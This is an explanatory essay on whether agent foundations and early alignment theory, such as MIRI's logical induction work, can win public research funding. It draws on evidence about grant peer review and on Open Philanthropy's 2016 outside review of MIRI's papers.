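# Can agent foundations and early-stage alignment theory be publicly funded?

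## Agent foundations and the kinds of money that pay for research

Agent foundations is conceptual and mathematical research on idealised agents, which are systems that reason about the world and choose actions in pursuit of goals. Its aim is to understand how advanced AI could be made safe. It is part of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing AI models, but agent foundations researchers mostly prove theorems or try to work out which theorems would be worth proving. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute retitled its agenda in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda it was about to start.

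Philanthropists have paid for most agent foundations research. Governments might be able to fund it too, since they pay for a great deal of other basic research, including very abstract mathematics. But agent foundations has few near-term deliverables and no settled standards of success, and public funders usually want at least one of the two.

MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), argues for doing theory first. It compares the present understanding of intelligence with the understanding of chess before computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can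 build the full tree, but without the idea of it nobody could explain why a practical chess program should work. Soares and Fallenstein concede that application came before theory in many fields, but they claim that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

They also chose their problems deliberately, looking for ones that allowed immediate progress, bore on alignment in particular, could not safely be handed over to an AI system, and were being studied by few others. The last criterion makes funding harder to get, because few people are qualified to referee work on a problem that few people study.

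### A worked example: pricing unproved theorems

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π will put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. Standard probability theory forbids this. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, trace recognition of this problem to 1950. Probability theory can handle ignorance about the world, such as a coin toss nobody has seen, but not ignorance about the consequences of what one already knows, which is called logical uncertainty. Mathematicians often face logical uncertainty when they judge unproven conjectures, such as the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ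 by two. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more trust in the conjecture, but they could not use probability theory to work out how much more.

An AI system is in the same position when it reasons about a program that would take too long to run, possibly its own. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of an agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, and takes the ten if it finds no reason to do otherwise. Given enough time to search, it takes the five because it finds a proof that taking the ten would earn nothing. The proof is sound because a false premise implies anything, and the agent does not take the ten.

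The answer in *Logical Induction* is to treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. It needs four ingredients:

- A deductive process D, for instance a theorem prover. Dₙ is the set of statements it has proved by day n.
- A sequence of prices P. Pₙ(φ), a number between 0 and 1, is the price on day n of a share that pays one dollar if the statement φ is true.
- A trader T, a program that reads the prices each day and issues orders to buy and sell. Tₙ is its order for day n, including the cash that changes hands. The trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce Tₙ grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
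- Worlds W, which are assignments of true or false to every statement. PC(Dₙ) is the set of worlds that do not contradict, by simple Boolean logic, what the prover has established by day n.

W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is then the trader's net worth on day n if W is the true world. Collect all such values:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader risks a limited loss and could make unlimited gains. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

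Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof arrives, the trader could conceivably lose everything it has spent. Once the proof arrives, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day without end, so these prices fail the criterion. Under the older "Dutch book" argument for probability theory, no bookmaker should be able to extract a sure profit from a rational person. A bookmaker who knows a theorem that the person does not can always do that, so only a logically omniscient reasoner passes. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only bookmakers who can compute their bets efficiently.

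Their main theorem is that a computable procedure can meet this standard for any deductive process. The procedure lists every efficient trader, gives each a budget and a small weight, pools their orders, and looks for prices at which the pool makes almost no profit. Such prices exist because the rules require traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change.

Several results follow from this criterion. If an efficient program can generate a series of true theorems, their prices approach one dollar as quickly as the program generates them, however long the proofs take. If no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" settles near ten cents. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability.

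Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use", and they prove that no computable function gives the time a user must wait before the price of a provable statement comes close to one dollar. A user cannot direct the procedure to concentrate on a particular conjecture. The procedure also does not guarantee sensible answers to questions with impossible premises, which the agent with the two bills needed. The researchers did not test it on a real AI system, and they left open the empirical question of whether a cut-down version would work in some limited domain. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that the procedure's way of updating its beliefs is not very transparent. A funder who wanted a theorem would have got one, but the work produced neither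 a safer AI system nor a measurement on an existing one.

### The main lines of work

MIRI's original agenda covered agents that reliably pursue their goals, agents that tolerate their designers' errors, and ways for agents to learn human values. The first of these areas included logical uncertainty. By 2019 Demski and Garrabrant had recast much of the agenda as the problem of "embedded agency", which is how to describe an agent that is smaller than its environment, part of it, and made of the same stuff. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists MIRI's agent foundations work as closed in 2024.

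Vanessa Kosoy, who works at two small research organisations, ALTER and CORAL, leads a second line of research. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could be used to prove an AI design is aligned under certain assumptions, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which no computer can run and which places the agent outside the world. The agenda has since received a grant from ARIA, a British government agency.

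John Wentworth's central hypothesis about natural abstractions, as *Natural Abstractions* summarises it, is that many different minds learn to use similar concepts. *Natural Latents*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, examines when one agent's internal variables can be translated into those of another agent that makes the same predictions using different variables. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, this matters for alignment because people express their values in their own concepts, so a machine has to find the same concepts to follow those values. One survey entry, *Natural abstractions*, estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that would have simplified the theory, then found a fatal flaw in it and marked the problem as open again.

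### A field without agreed standards

People inside and outside agent foundations often call it "preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on which problems matter, which methods are legitimate and what a solution looks like. The word goes back to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's account, researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a body of accepted achievements that settles these questions. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each have to build the subject up from the beginning, as they did in the study of light before Newton.

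Logical uncertainty fits the description rather well. Garrabrant and colleagues say a major obstacle is that nobody knows what would count as a satisfactory solution. They say the usual tactic is to list properties that a good reasoner should have and see which can be satisfied together. Their procedure satisfies the first twelve of the seventeen properties they list, and three of the seventeen are provably incompatible with one another. A mathematician can check every step of the proofs and still have no view on whether these were the right twelve. Peer review is good at checking proofs, but agent foundations needs a sympathetic reader to judge the choice of properties.

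Other theoretical work on alignment has less of this trouble. "Alignment theory" is the broader term, covering both agent foundations and work built on established fields such as complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a research agenda that draws on such fields. AISI's *Learning Theory* treats misalignment as partly a failure of learning, because a model can score well on its training objective and then act unsafely in situations it wasn't trained on. Learning theorists already study how well systems perform outside their training data. They have journals and conferences, and they can judge how strong a result is without first settling what AI will look like in twenty years.

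The two sorts of alignment theory are not sharply divided, and Kosoy's agenda is close to the boundary. Learning theorists often judge an agent by its regret, meaning the reward it loses by having to learn instead of knowing the best policy from the start. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adopts that standard and concentrates on cases where it breaks down. For example, an agent might be in one of two worlds. In the first, action A leads irreversibly to a bad outcome and action B to a good one; in the second, the outcomes are reversed. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot learn by trying, so no useful bound on its regret exists. A learning theorist can see that this is a real gap in the theory, but their training does not help much in judging whether filling it would make AI safer. Public funders may well treat the two sorts of theory differently, so evidence that they support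 one is weak evidence about the other.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

Research money differs in who makes the decision and what that person has to be convinced of. Four kinds matter here.

**Investigator-led grants** pay for projects that researchers themselves propose. Bodies such as the US National Science Foundation and the British research councils work largely this way. A peer review panel of researchers scores competing proposals on scientific merit and feasibility. Officials then fund the best-scoring proposals until the budget runs out, and the score a proposal must reach is called the payline. Applicants don't have to promise a product, but they do have to persuade reviewers from neighbouring fields, and even the fields nearest to agent foundations are fairly distant from it.

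**Mission agencies**, such as the US Office of Naval Research and AISI, whose purpose is AI security, fund research to serve a stated government purpose. Their officials may take advice from outside reviewers, but they also ask whether the work will help the mission. This could favour agent foundations, since its rationale is entirely practical. But officials could equally reject it, because getting from a theorem about idealised reasoners to a safer product takes many steps, each open to dispute.

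**Programme-director agencies** give one official a budget and wide discretion. The American defence agency DARPA is the model, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) copied much of it. DARPA also has a mission, but it chooses projects differently from most mission agencies. The programme director designs a programme around a thesis and picks projects largely on personal judgement, so researchers need to convince only one person. But the director usually sets milestones, which are results agreed in advance and used to check progress and sometimes to release payment, and the programme ends after a fixed term.

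**Philanthropy** answers to donors and can use any procedure they will accept. The grant that supported *Logical Induction* came from a request for proposals by the Future of Life Institute, a charity, which is fairly similar in form to a public call. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, used more of that freedom in 2016, when it gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research. It had decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Among its reasons for giving were that its own assessment might be wrong, since people clearly qualified to judge the work were hard to find, and that MIRI was likely to draw less money than most research from traditional sources. A peer review panel could hardly fund a proposal for those reasons, because its job is to rank proposals on their merits. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it was unlikely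 to keep renewing the grant beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

Whether public money can suit agent foundations involves three questions, which people who argue about it tend to conflate. The first is whether such work can win public money, which depends on panels, the wording of calls and who is running a programme. The second is whether the work can keep that money without changing. A researcher who wins a grant by promising milestones may spend the next three years on whatever can meet them, and funding requirements can easily redirect a field that has not settled on its problems. The third is whether the field should seek public money, even if it can win it and keep it without changing. Applications and reports might take more time than the grants justify, or private donors might be better judges of this kind of work.

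## How grant panels score unconventional proposals

To apply for an investigator-led grant, a researcher submits a proposal describing a problem, a method, a budget and past work. Officials check that it fits the scheme and choose reviewers from a standing panel or from outside. The reviewers score it on fixed criteria. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the biomedical funder that many studies of peer review have examined, the criteria for many years were significance, approach, innovation, the investigator's skill and the research environment. Reviewers first scored proposals alone, then met as a panel to discuss the stronger ones and score them again. Officials averaged the final scores and ranked the proposals. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reports that the NIH's funding cutoff was the best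 20% of proposals or tighter, and near the best 10% at some institutes.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research in all fields, reviews proposals in two rounds. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) describes the process between 2007 and 2013. A panel of 13 to 17 people read between 100 and 200 short proposals, each with a CV, and advanced slightly more than a fifth of them to the second round. Typically, five to eight outside experts then commented on each full proposal, and the panel funded about half of these. Panel members usually talked through their disagreements until they reached consensus.

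### A worked example

Suppose five reviewers score three proposals from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, and a proposal is funded if its average score reaches the payline of 3.9. Under a second rule, which funders call a golden ticket, any reviewer may also choose one proposal to fund even though its average is below the payline.

| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Clears the payline? | Wins if a supporter uses a golden ticket? |
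|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | Yes | Does not need one |
| Divisive | 5, 5, 5, 2, 1 | 3.6 | No | Yes |
| Weak, with one admirer | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | No | Yes |

Averaging scores funds the conventional proposal and rejects the divisive one, even though three of the five reviewers preferred the divisive one, enough for it to win a majority vote. With a golden ticket, the divisive proposal is funded, and if the budget covers only one grant, the conventional proposal is not.

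The divisive proposal's outcome also depends more on who reviews it. Officials could have picked ten different panels of three from these five reviewers. The conventional proposal would clear the payline with all ten, while the divisive one would clear it with four: the panel of three enthusiasts, and the three panels that combine two enthusiasts with the reviewer who gave a 2.

Proposals in agent foundations could easily get scores like these. A reviewer who thinks *Logical Induction* identifies the right properties for a reasoner to have might give a follow-up proposal a 5. Another might accept every proof in the paper but give the proposal a 1 because they see no way to get from those results to a safer AI system.

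### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers disagree a great deal, even about ordinary proposals. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports that 43 reviewers, assessing the same group of 25 applications in a copy of the NIH process, showed no agreement on quality in either their scores or their written critiques. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), a set of slides by team members Carnes and Pier, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and 0.8 counts as reliable. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between different panels, which is no better than chance.

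Each reviewer was fairly consistent, but part of the trouble was that they had no common way to convert a count of weaknesses into a score, as one of the investigators told Hamilton (2018) in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. The experiment was also a hard test because NIH had eventually funded all the proposals, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, so the reviewers were separating good work from very good work.

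A much larger data set without that restriction gives a less bleak picture. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, assembled 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging over more reviewers helps, and a standard formula predicts by how much. If one review has reliability r, the mean of k independent reviews has reliability

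k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.2, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of nine has a reliability of 0.69. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports similar figures, 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine, from a trial at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder. The unit is a government team that runs experiments on how UKRI awards its money. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders, which had three to five reviewers per application, would need 8 to 14 to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

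Reviewers agree more about which proposals to reject than about which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding 81–82% of the time for poor proposals but only 33–35% of the time for the best ones. This is a problem for proposals with obvious gaps, such as no foreseeable application. But random disagreement does not by itself disadvantage unconventional work, and will sometimes get it funded, so showing that panels are biased against such work requires a different kind of evidence.

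### Whether panels mark down novelty

The closest thing to a direct test is *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), an experiment run within a real grant competition on endocrine-related disease at a US medical school. The researchers randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 evaluators, about 15 per evaluator, and hid everyone's names. The evaluators scored proposals on a ten-point scale, giving 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The researchers measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its subject keywords, assigned by a librarian, had never appeared together in the medical literature.

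The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, or roughly one standard deviation, after adjustment for topic, the author's record and features of the text. Most of the drop occurred among the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, a little extra novelty raised the score.

This result is weaker than it looks. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. The estimate uses only the 689 pairs for which they had the applicants' records, and it depends heavily on the adjustments. Without any adjustments, the drop shrinks to 0.25 points (standard error 0.20), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They also could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were less promising on average.

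Random assignment gives much firmer support to Boudreau and colleagues' other main finding, which is that evaluators were harsher on work close to their own. The evaluators nearest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than those farthest from it. Rivalry does not explain this well, because harshness rose steadily with closeness, with no jump for the nearest work, and did not vary with the evaluator's seniority. Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of the faults. The penalty for novelty was about the same for near and far evaluators, so a funder could not remove it by choosing reviewers closer to the subject or farther from it.

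Veugelers and colleagues looked for the same bias at the ERC, which was founded to support "high risk/high gain" research. Their sample covered 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013, but they didn't have the text of the proposals, so they measured each applicant's novelty by their publications over the previous five years. An applicant counted as novel if at least one of their papers was in the most novel 1% of its field, meaning that it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, especially journals from distant subjects. About 14% of applicants met this standard.

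In the raw figures, applicants with highly novel papers did about as well as others, but they did worse when Veugelers and colleagues compared applicants with similar citation records, output, career stage, country and panel. Their estimates imply that if an applicant with neither a highly novel nor a very highly cited paper has a 10% chance of a grant, a similar applicant with a highly novel paper has about a 7% chance. The chance is about 20% with a very highly cited paper and about 15% with both. A strong citation record therefore more than offsets the penalty, but applicants with highly novel papers still do worse than others who are equally well cited. In the published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) report that the penalty is worse for early-career applicants and for those outside the top host institutions. Applicants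 from an organisation the size of MIRI or ALTER would probably be in the second group, and often in both.

*Novel ideas bold bets*, a reply to the study from Science|Business, defends the panels by citing the achievements of ERC grantees, including Nobel prizes and a large share of the most cited papers. These achievements are good evidence that the panels pick able people, but we can learn little from them about the novel applicants the panels turned down. Veugelers and colleagues had themselves found that panels strongly favour applicants with highly cited work.

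Studies of several other funders show a similar pattern. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) found that scientists with a record of novel work were more likely than others to apply to a leading Swiss programme, but received lower ratings and won fewer grants. Veugelers and colleagues also describe a study of more than 18,000 Australian proposals, in which success became less likely as proposals drew on more distant fields. At the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, new and diverse teams did worse. None of these studies measures how good the rejected work would have been. But they mostly find the same pattern using different measures in different countries, so some penalty for novelty seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

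### Whether scores predict results

Evidence from NIH is mixed on whether panels avoid the most promising unconventional work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* recounts an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer follow-up patents and 19% fewer high-impact papers. The relationship held after adjustment for the applicants' earlier work. The drop was steepest for high-impact papers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that panels systematically miss breakthroughs.

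Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that panels had scored in the best 20%, because proposals with worse scores are now rarely funded. They tested how well the scores distinguished grants with above-median citations from those with below-median citations. The result was 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity, and only grants in the top 2% clearly stood out from the rest.

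These two results are compatible because grants with better scores do better on average over the whole range, but near the payline the score hardly helps to predict how a particular grant will turn out. Both analyses leave out the proposals that NIH rejected and rely heavily on citations. According to research that Veugelers and colleagues summarise, highly novel papers take longer to become influential and get more of their citations from outside their own field. A panel that avoided such work could still do fairly well when judged by citations.

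### From biomedicine to mathematics

Much of this evidence comes from medicine, and some of it transfers to other fields better than the rest. Reviewers in other fields also disagree. Hesselberg and colleagues found the least disagreement in mathematics and the natural sciences and the most in the humanities, but the gap was only about 13% of the average level. Nearly all the data for that comparison came from one funder, the Research Council of Norway. An earlier Austrian study, which used a different measure, found reviewing more reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences. It would therefore be unwise to assume that reviewers in mathematics agree much more than those in medicine.

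The evidence on novelty is harder to apply to mathematics. Boudreau and colleagues studied short medical hypotheses, which evaluators could compare with a large body of experimental results. A mathematician usually proposes to prove something, and has at most some partial results and an argument that the problem is worth the effort. The ERC study is a better guide because 47% of its applicants worked in physical sciences and engineering, a group that includes mathematics. However, its main estimates pool all fields, including the 39% of applicants in life sciences, so they give no separate figure for mathematicians.

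A panel of mathematicians might also hurt agent foundations by agreeing with one another. They share a sense of which problems are deep and which techniques are interesting, and they can use it to judge a new conjecture in number theory. But the case for a problem in agent foundations rests largely on claims about what advanced AI will be like, which mathematicians have no professional reason to accept. If five reviewers all thought the mathematics competent and the motivation doubtful, they would give the proposal five middling scores. It would fail, and a golden ticket would not help because no reviewer would strongly support it.

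### Finding peers for a small field

A preparadigmatic field may have very few people who can serve as peer reviewers. By the estimate in the previous section, perhaps one to ten researchers work full-time on natural abstractions. Even if all of them were available to review a proposal, there might not be enough to provide the 8 to 14 reviewers needed according to the Norwegian figures, and at least one would presumably be ineligible for having written it.

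Funders normally exclude an applicant's recent co-authors and colleagues from reviewing the proposal. In a field this small, that could remove nearly everyone who knows the subject. Funders can then turn to logicians, learning theorists or philosophers, who may not know why anyone chose the problem. Or they can relax the rule and ask insiders, who understand why but may be the applicant's friends or competitors for the same few donors. Open Philanthropy faced a similar dilemma in 2016, when it needed people to assess MIRI's papers.

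The medical school experiment gives only limited reassurance that insiders would set aside self-interest. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of it, but they had 142 evaluators and could hide the applicants' names. Hiding names achieves little when every qualified reader can recognise an author from the problem and the notation. Insiders might also disagree with one another. In the Norwegian data, reviewers whom funders had chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed with one another about 15% more than other reviewers did. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts may be more aware of points on which informed people differ, though funders may also send them the most complicated proposals.

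### Changing how panels decide

One inexpensive remedy is to warn reviewers about the bias against novelty. A policy brief from the Research Council of Norway recommends this, along with diverse panels and lighter workloads. The ERC's experience suggests that instruction alone has little effect. Its Scientific Council reminded panel members at an introductory meeting that the mission was high risk and high gain, but the penalty still appeared. Veugelers and colleagues quote a panel member who told applicants not to be "fooled" by the slogan and to remember feasibility.

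UKRI has tried distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call score one another's proposals. The Metascience Unit reports that this cut about three months from the process, making it 53–65% faster than typical UKRI calls. It also makes it practical to have many reviewers per proposal, which is how the unit could measure reliability with nine. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* reports that 66.2% of survey respondents disagreed strongly or very strongly that the process would find appropriate reviewers for their application. The government still plans to extend it to every UKRI research council, according to Research on Research Institute's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*.

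The effect on agent foundations would depend on the call. In a general mathematics call, the other applicants reviewing the proposal would be mathematicians with no particular interest in AI safety. In a dedicated call, the reviewers would know the subject, but they would be competing for the same money.

Another current experiment could eventually disadvantage unconventional proposals. Stafford (2026) describes a study, with UKRI as the leading participant, of whether agency staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. The predictions do not currently affect awards. If funders later used them to reject proposals before review, an agent foundations proposal would have to convince a generalist official before any specialist saw it.

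Partial lotteries are based on the premise that panels cannot make fine distinctions between proposals. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% of proposals and let funders choose among them at random or according to their programme's priorities. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. The UK Metascience Unit examined a more cautious version, in which only fundable proposals near the budget cutoff enter the draw. After simulations and trials, the unit judged the evidence insufficient to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool.

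In the worked example, a lottery among proposals with mean scores between 3.5 and 4.1 would give the divisive proposal the same chance as the conventional one. This would help proposals that just miss the payline, but the panel's scores would still decide which proposals enter the draw. If the penalty for novelty is close to what Boudreau and colleagues estimate, many of the most novel proposals will score well below that range.

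**Golden tickets**, which let one convinced reviewer approve a proposal alone, deal more directly with divided panels. Veugelers and colleagues explain that consensus may be bad for risky research because a proposal that could end in either a breakthrough or nothing is likely to split opinion, and a group that has to agree will tend to choose something safer. Golden tickets seem well suited to agent foundations, where a funder might find one sympathetic expert for a panel but hardly a majority. They give that expert the sort of discretion over a single proposal that an ARIA programme director has over a whole budget.

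The case for golden tickets is mostly theoretical, though, and the third proposal in the table illustrates a risk. A single reviewer can get a friend's proposal funded, and in a small field the convinced expert will often know the applicant. Giving each reviewer only one ticket per round would at least make them choose carefully. Reviewers might also leave their tickets unused. The US National Science Foundation once let its officers fund high-risk research without outside review. According to an evaluation that Veugelers and colleagues cite, the officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available, even though a number of the projects they funded had transformative results.

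**Funding people rather than projects** means the panel does not have to judge a research plan in detail. The best-known evidence concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American philanthropic funder that supports biomedical researchers for seven years and gives less weight to preliminary data. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared its researchers with a matched sample of scientists on NIH grants. According to Veugelers and colleagues' summary, the HHMI group used more novel keywords and produced more hits and more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. Azoulay and his co-authors said they could not tell how much of this was due to HHMI's choice of people and how much to its longer grants and its patience about early results.

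Longer grants with fewer early demands would suit agent foundations, since nobody can say in advance which definitions will turn out to be useful. Choosing whom to fund is harder. A panel that funds people has to judge them by their records, and the ERC's panels clearly favoured applicants with highly cited papers. An established mathematician moving into agent foundations could do well under such a scheme, but someone who had already spent five years in the field, writing for a few dozen readers, would have much less to show.

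## What outside reviewers made of MIRI's papers in 2016 and 2017

In 2016, while deciding how much to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy paid academics to referee MIRI's papers on agent foundations and published many of their reports. This process, which was close to academic peer review, is the best-documented case of its kind and gives some idea of what a public funder's reviewers might say about the field.

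### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly to see whether new hires were productive and also to avoid older work that might involve Paul Christiano. He was one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors, all AI researchers, along with Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight external reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Its breakdown by paper covers only seven of the eight.

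| Work | Subject | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Theorem provers that can partly vouch for their own proofs | Two advisors, one external reviewer |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | The best estimates a program can make of answers that are too hard to compute exactly | Two advisors, two external reviewers |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities for mathematical statements that respect the logical relations between them | Two advisors, two external reviewers |
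| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Prediction when the right answers may arrive very late or never | Two advisors, two external reviewers |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Market prices for unproved statements | Christiano and one programme officer |

The programme officer, Daniel Dewey, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, particularly how it was supposed to make AI safer. At the end, he and two colleagues met the advisors for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

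Open Philanthropy asked external reviewers to judge whether the arguments were sound and new, how hard the results were to get, and whether they improved understanding of reasoners who cannot work out every consequence of what they know. Only the advisors had to say whether the work would reduce risks from AI. They also judged how far each paper advanced MIRI's agenda on its own terms.

### Technical quality

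Open Philanthropy summarized the reviewers' view of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". *Optimal Predictors* got very mixed reviews. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the one clear exception to that view.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper concerns software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. Gödel showed that a consistent, sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. Fallenstein and Kumar instead used a hierarchy in which each level assumes that one more extremely large infinite set exists than the level below does. That extra assumption justifies trusting whatever the lower level proves. A program that starts n levels up can approve a chain of n successors.

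The external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) called Fallenstein and Kumar's result an important milestone. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any actual self-updating software, and the reviewer thought it might fail there in ways that were hard to predict.

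Reviewers were much less positive about *Inductive Coherence*. One could not see why its authors had chosen those particular properties for a reasoner to have, and pointed out that the procedure was extremely slow. This reviewer also suspected that there was no general way to tell how close an early answer was to the final one. After glancing at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer concluded that the researchers were clever but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the new method outperformed older ones.

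Both external reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* were unenthusiastic, but they disagreed about much else. One thought an expert could replicate the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. One listed earlier research that already allowed for unbounded delays, while the other did not know of any. The first reviewer also found gaps in the proof of the main theorem, but expected the authors could repair them.

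The advisors thought all the reviewed work together was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would produce substantially more.

Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It rejected the option of $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, though it thought there was a case for any amount between zero and that sum. It chose to make the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment, and partly for several reasons that had little to do with the five papers, including MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

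### Relevance to safer AI

The advisors generally did not think that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing risks from AI, although some thought it could help. Their published reviews suggest this opinion depended little on how good they thought the papers were. One advisor called *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research. Another rated it fairly typical. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were rated only slightly lower, if at all. The pattern rests on four reviews, and the advisor who read *Asymptotic Convergence* marked it down for its thin technical contribution. But the main disagreement seems to have been about what advanced AI would be like.

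The advisor who admired the HOL paper, for instance, expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it was convenient. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that he didn't expect practical AI to be based on logic either. He wrote that MIRI used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying reasoners who cannot deduce everything, and that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. Soares thought the real disagreement between MIRI and the advisors was over how hard it would be to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Computer scientists who referee a paper on theorem provers have no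 special expertise in either question.

The advisors strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. By "transformative", Open Philanthropy meant AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ten years later, that outcome looks much more likely. Deep learning underlies the leading AI systems, which prove famous conjectures, write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. By the advisors' reasoning, the case for funding the 2016 agenda is now weaker. Soares's hope that theory would steer the field towards a more principled kind of AI has also fared badly. But he also claimed that AI is hard to align when nobody understands how it reasons. That claim does not depend on deep learning failing, and people who accept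 it may think the need for theory has grown.

### MIRI's forecast and its reply

Before the reviews began, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that, whether or not MIRI had made progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer conversations than they had time for. Open Philanthropy went ahead because it saw no compelling alternative.

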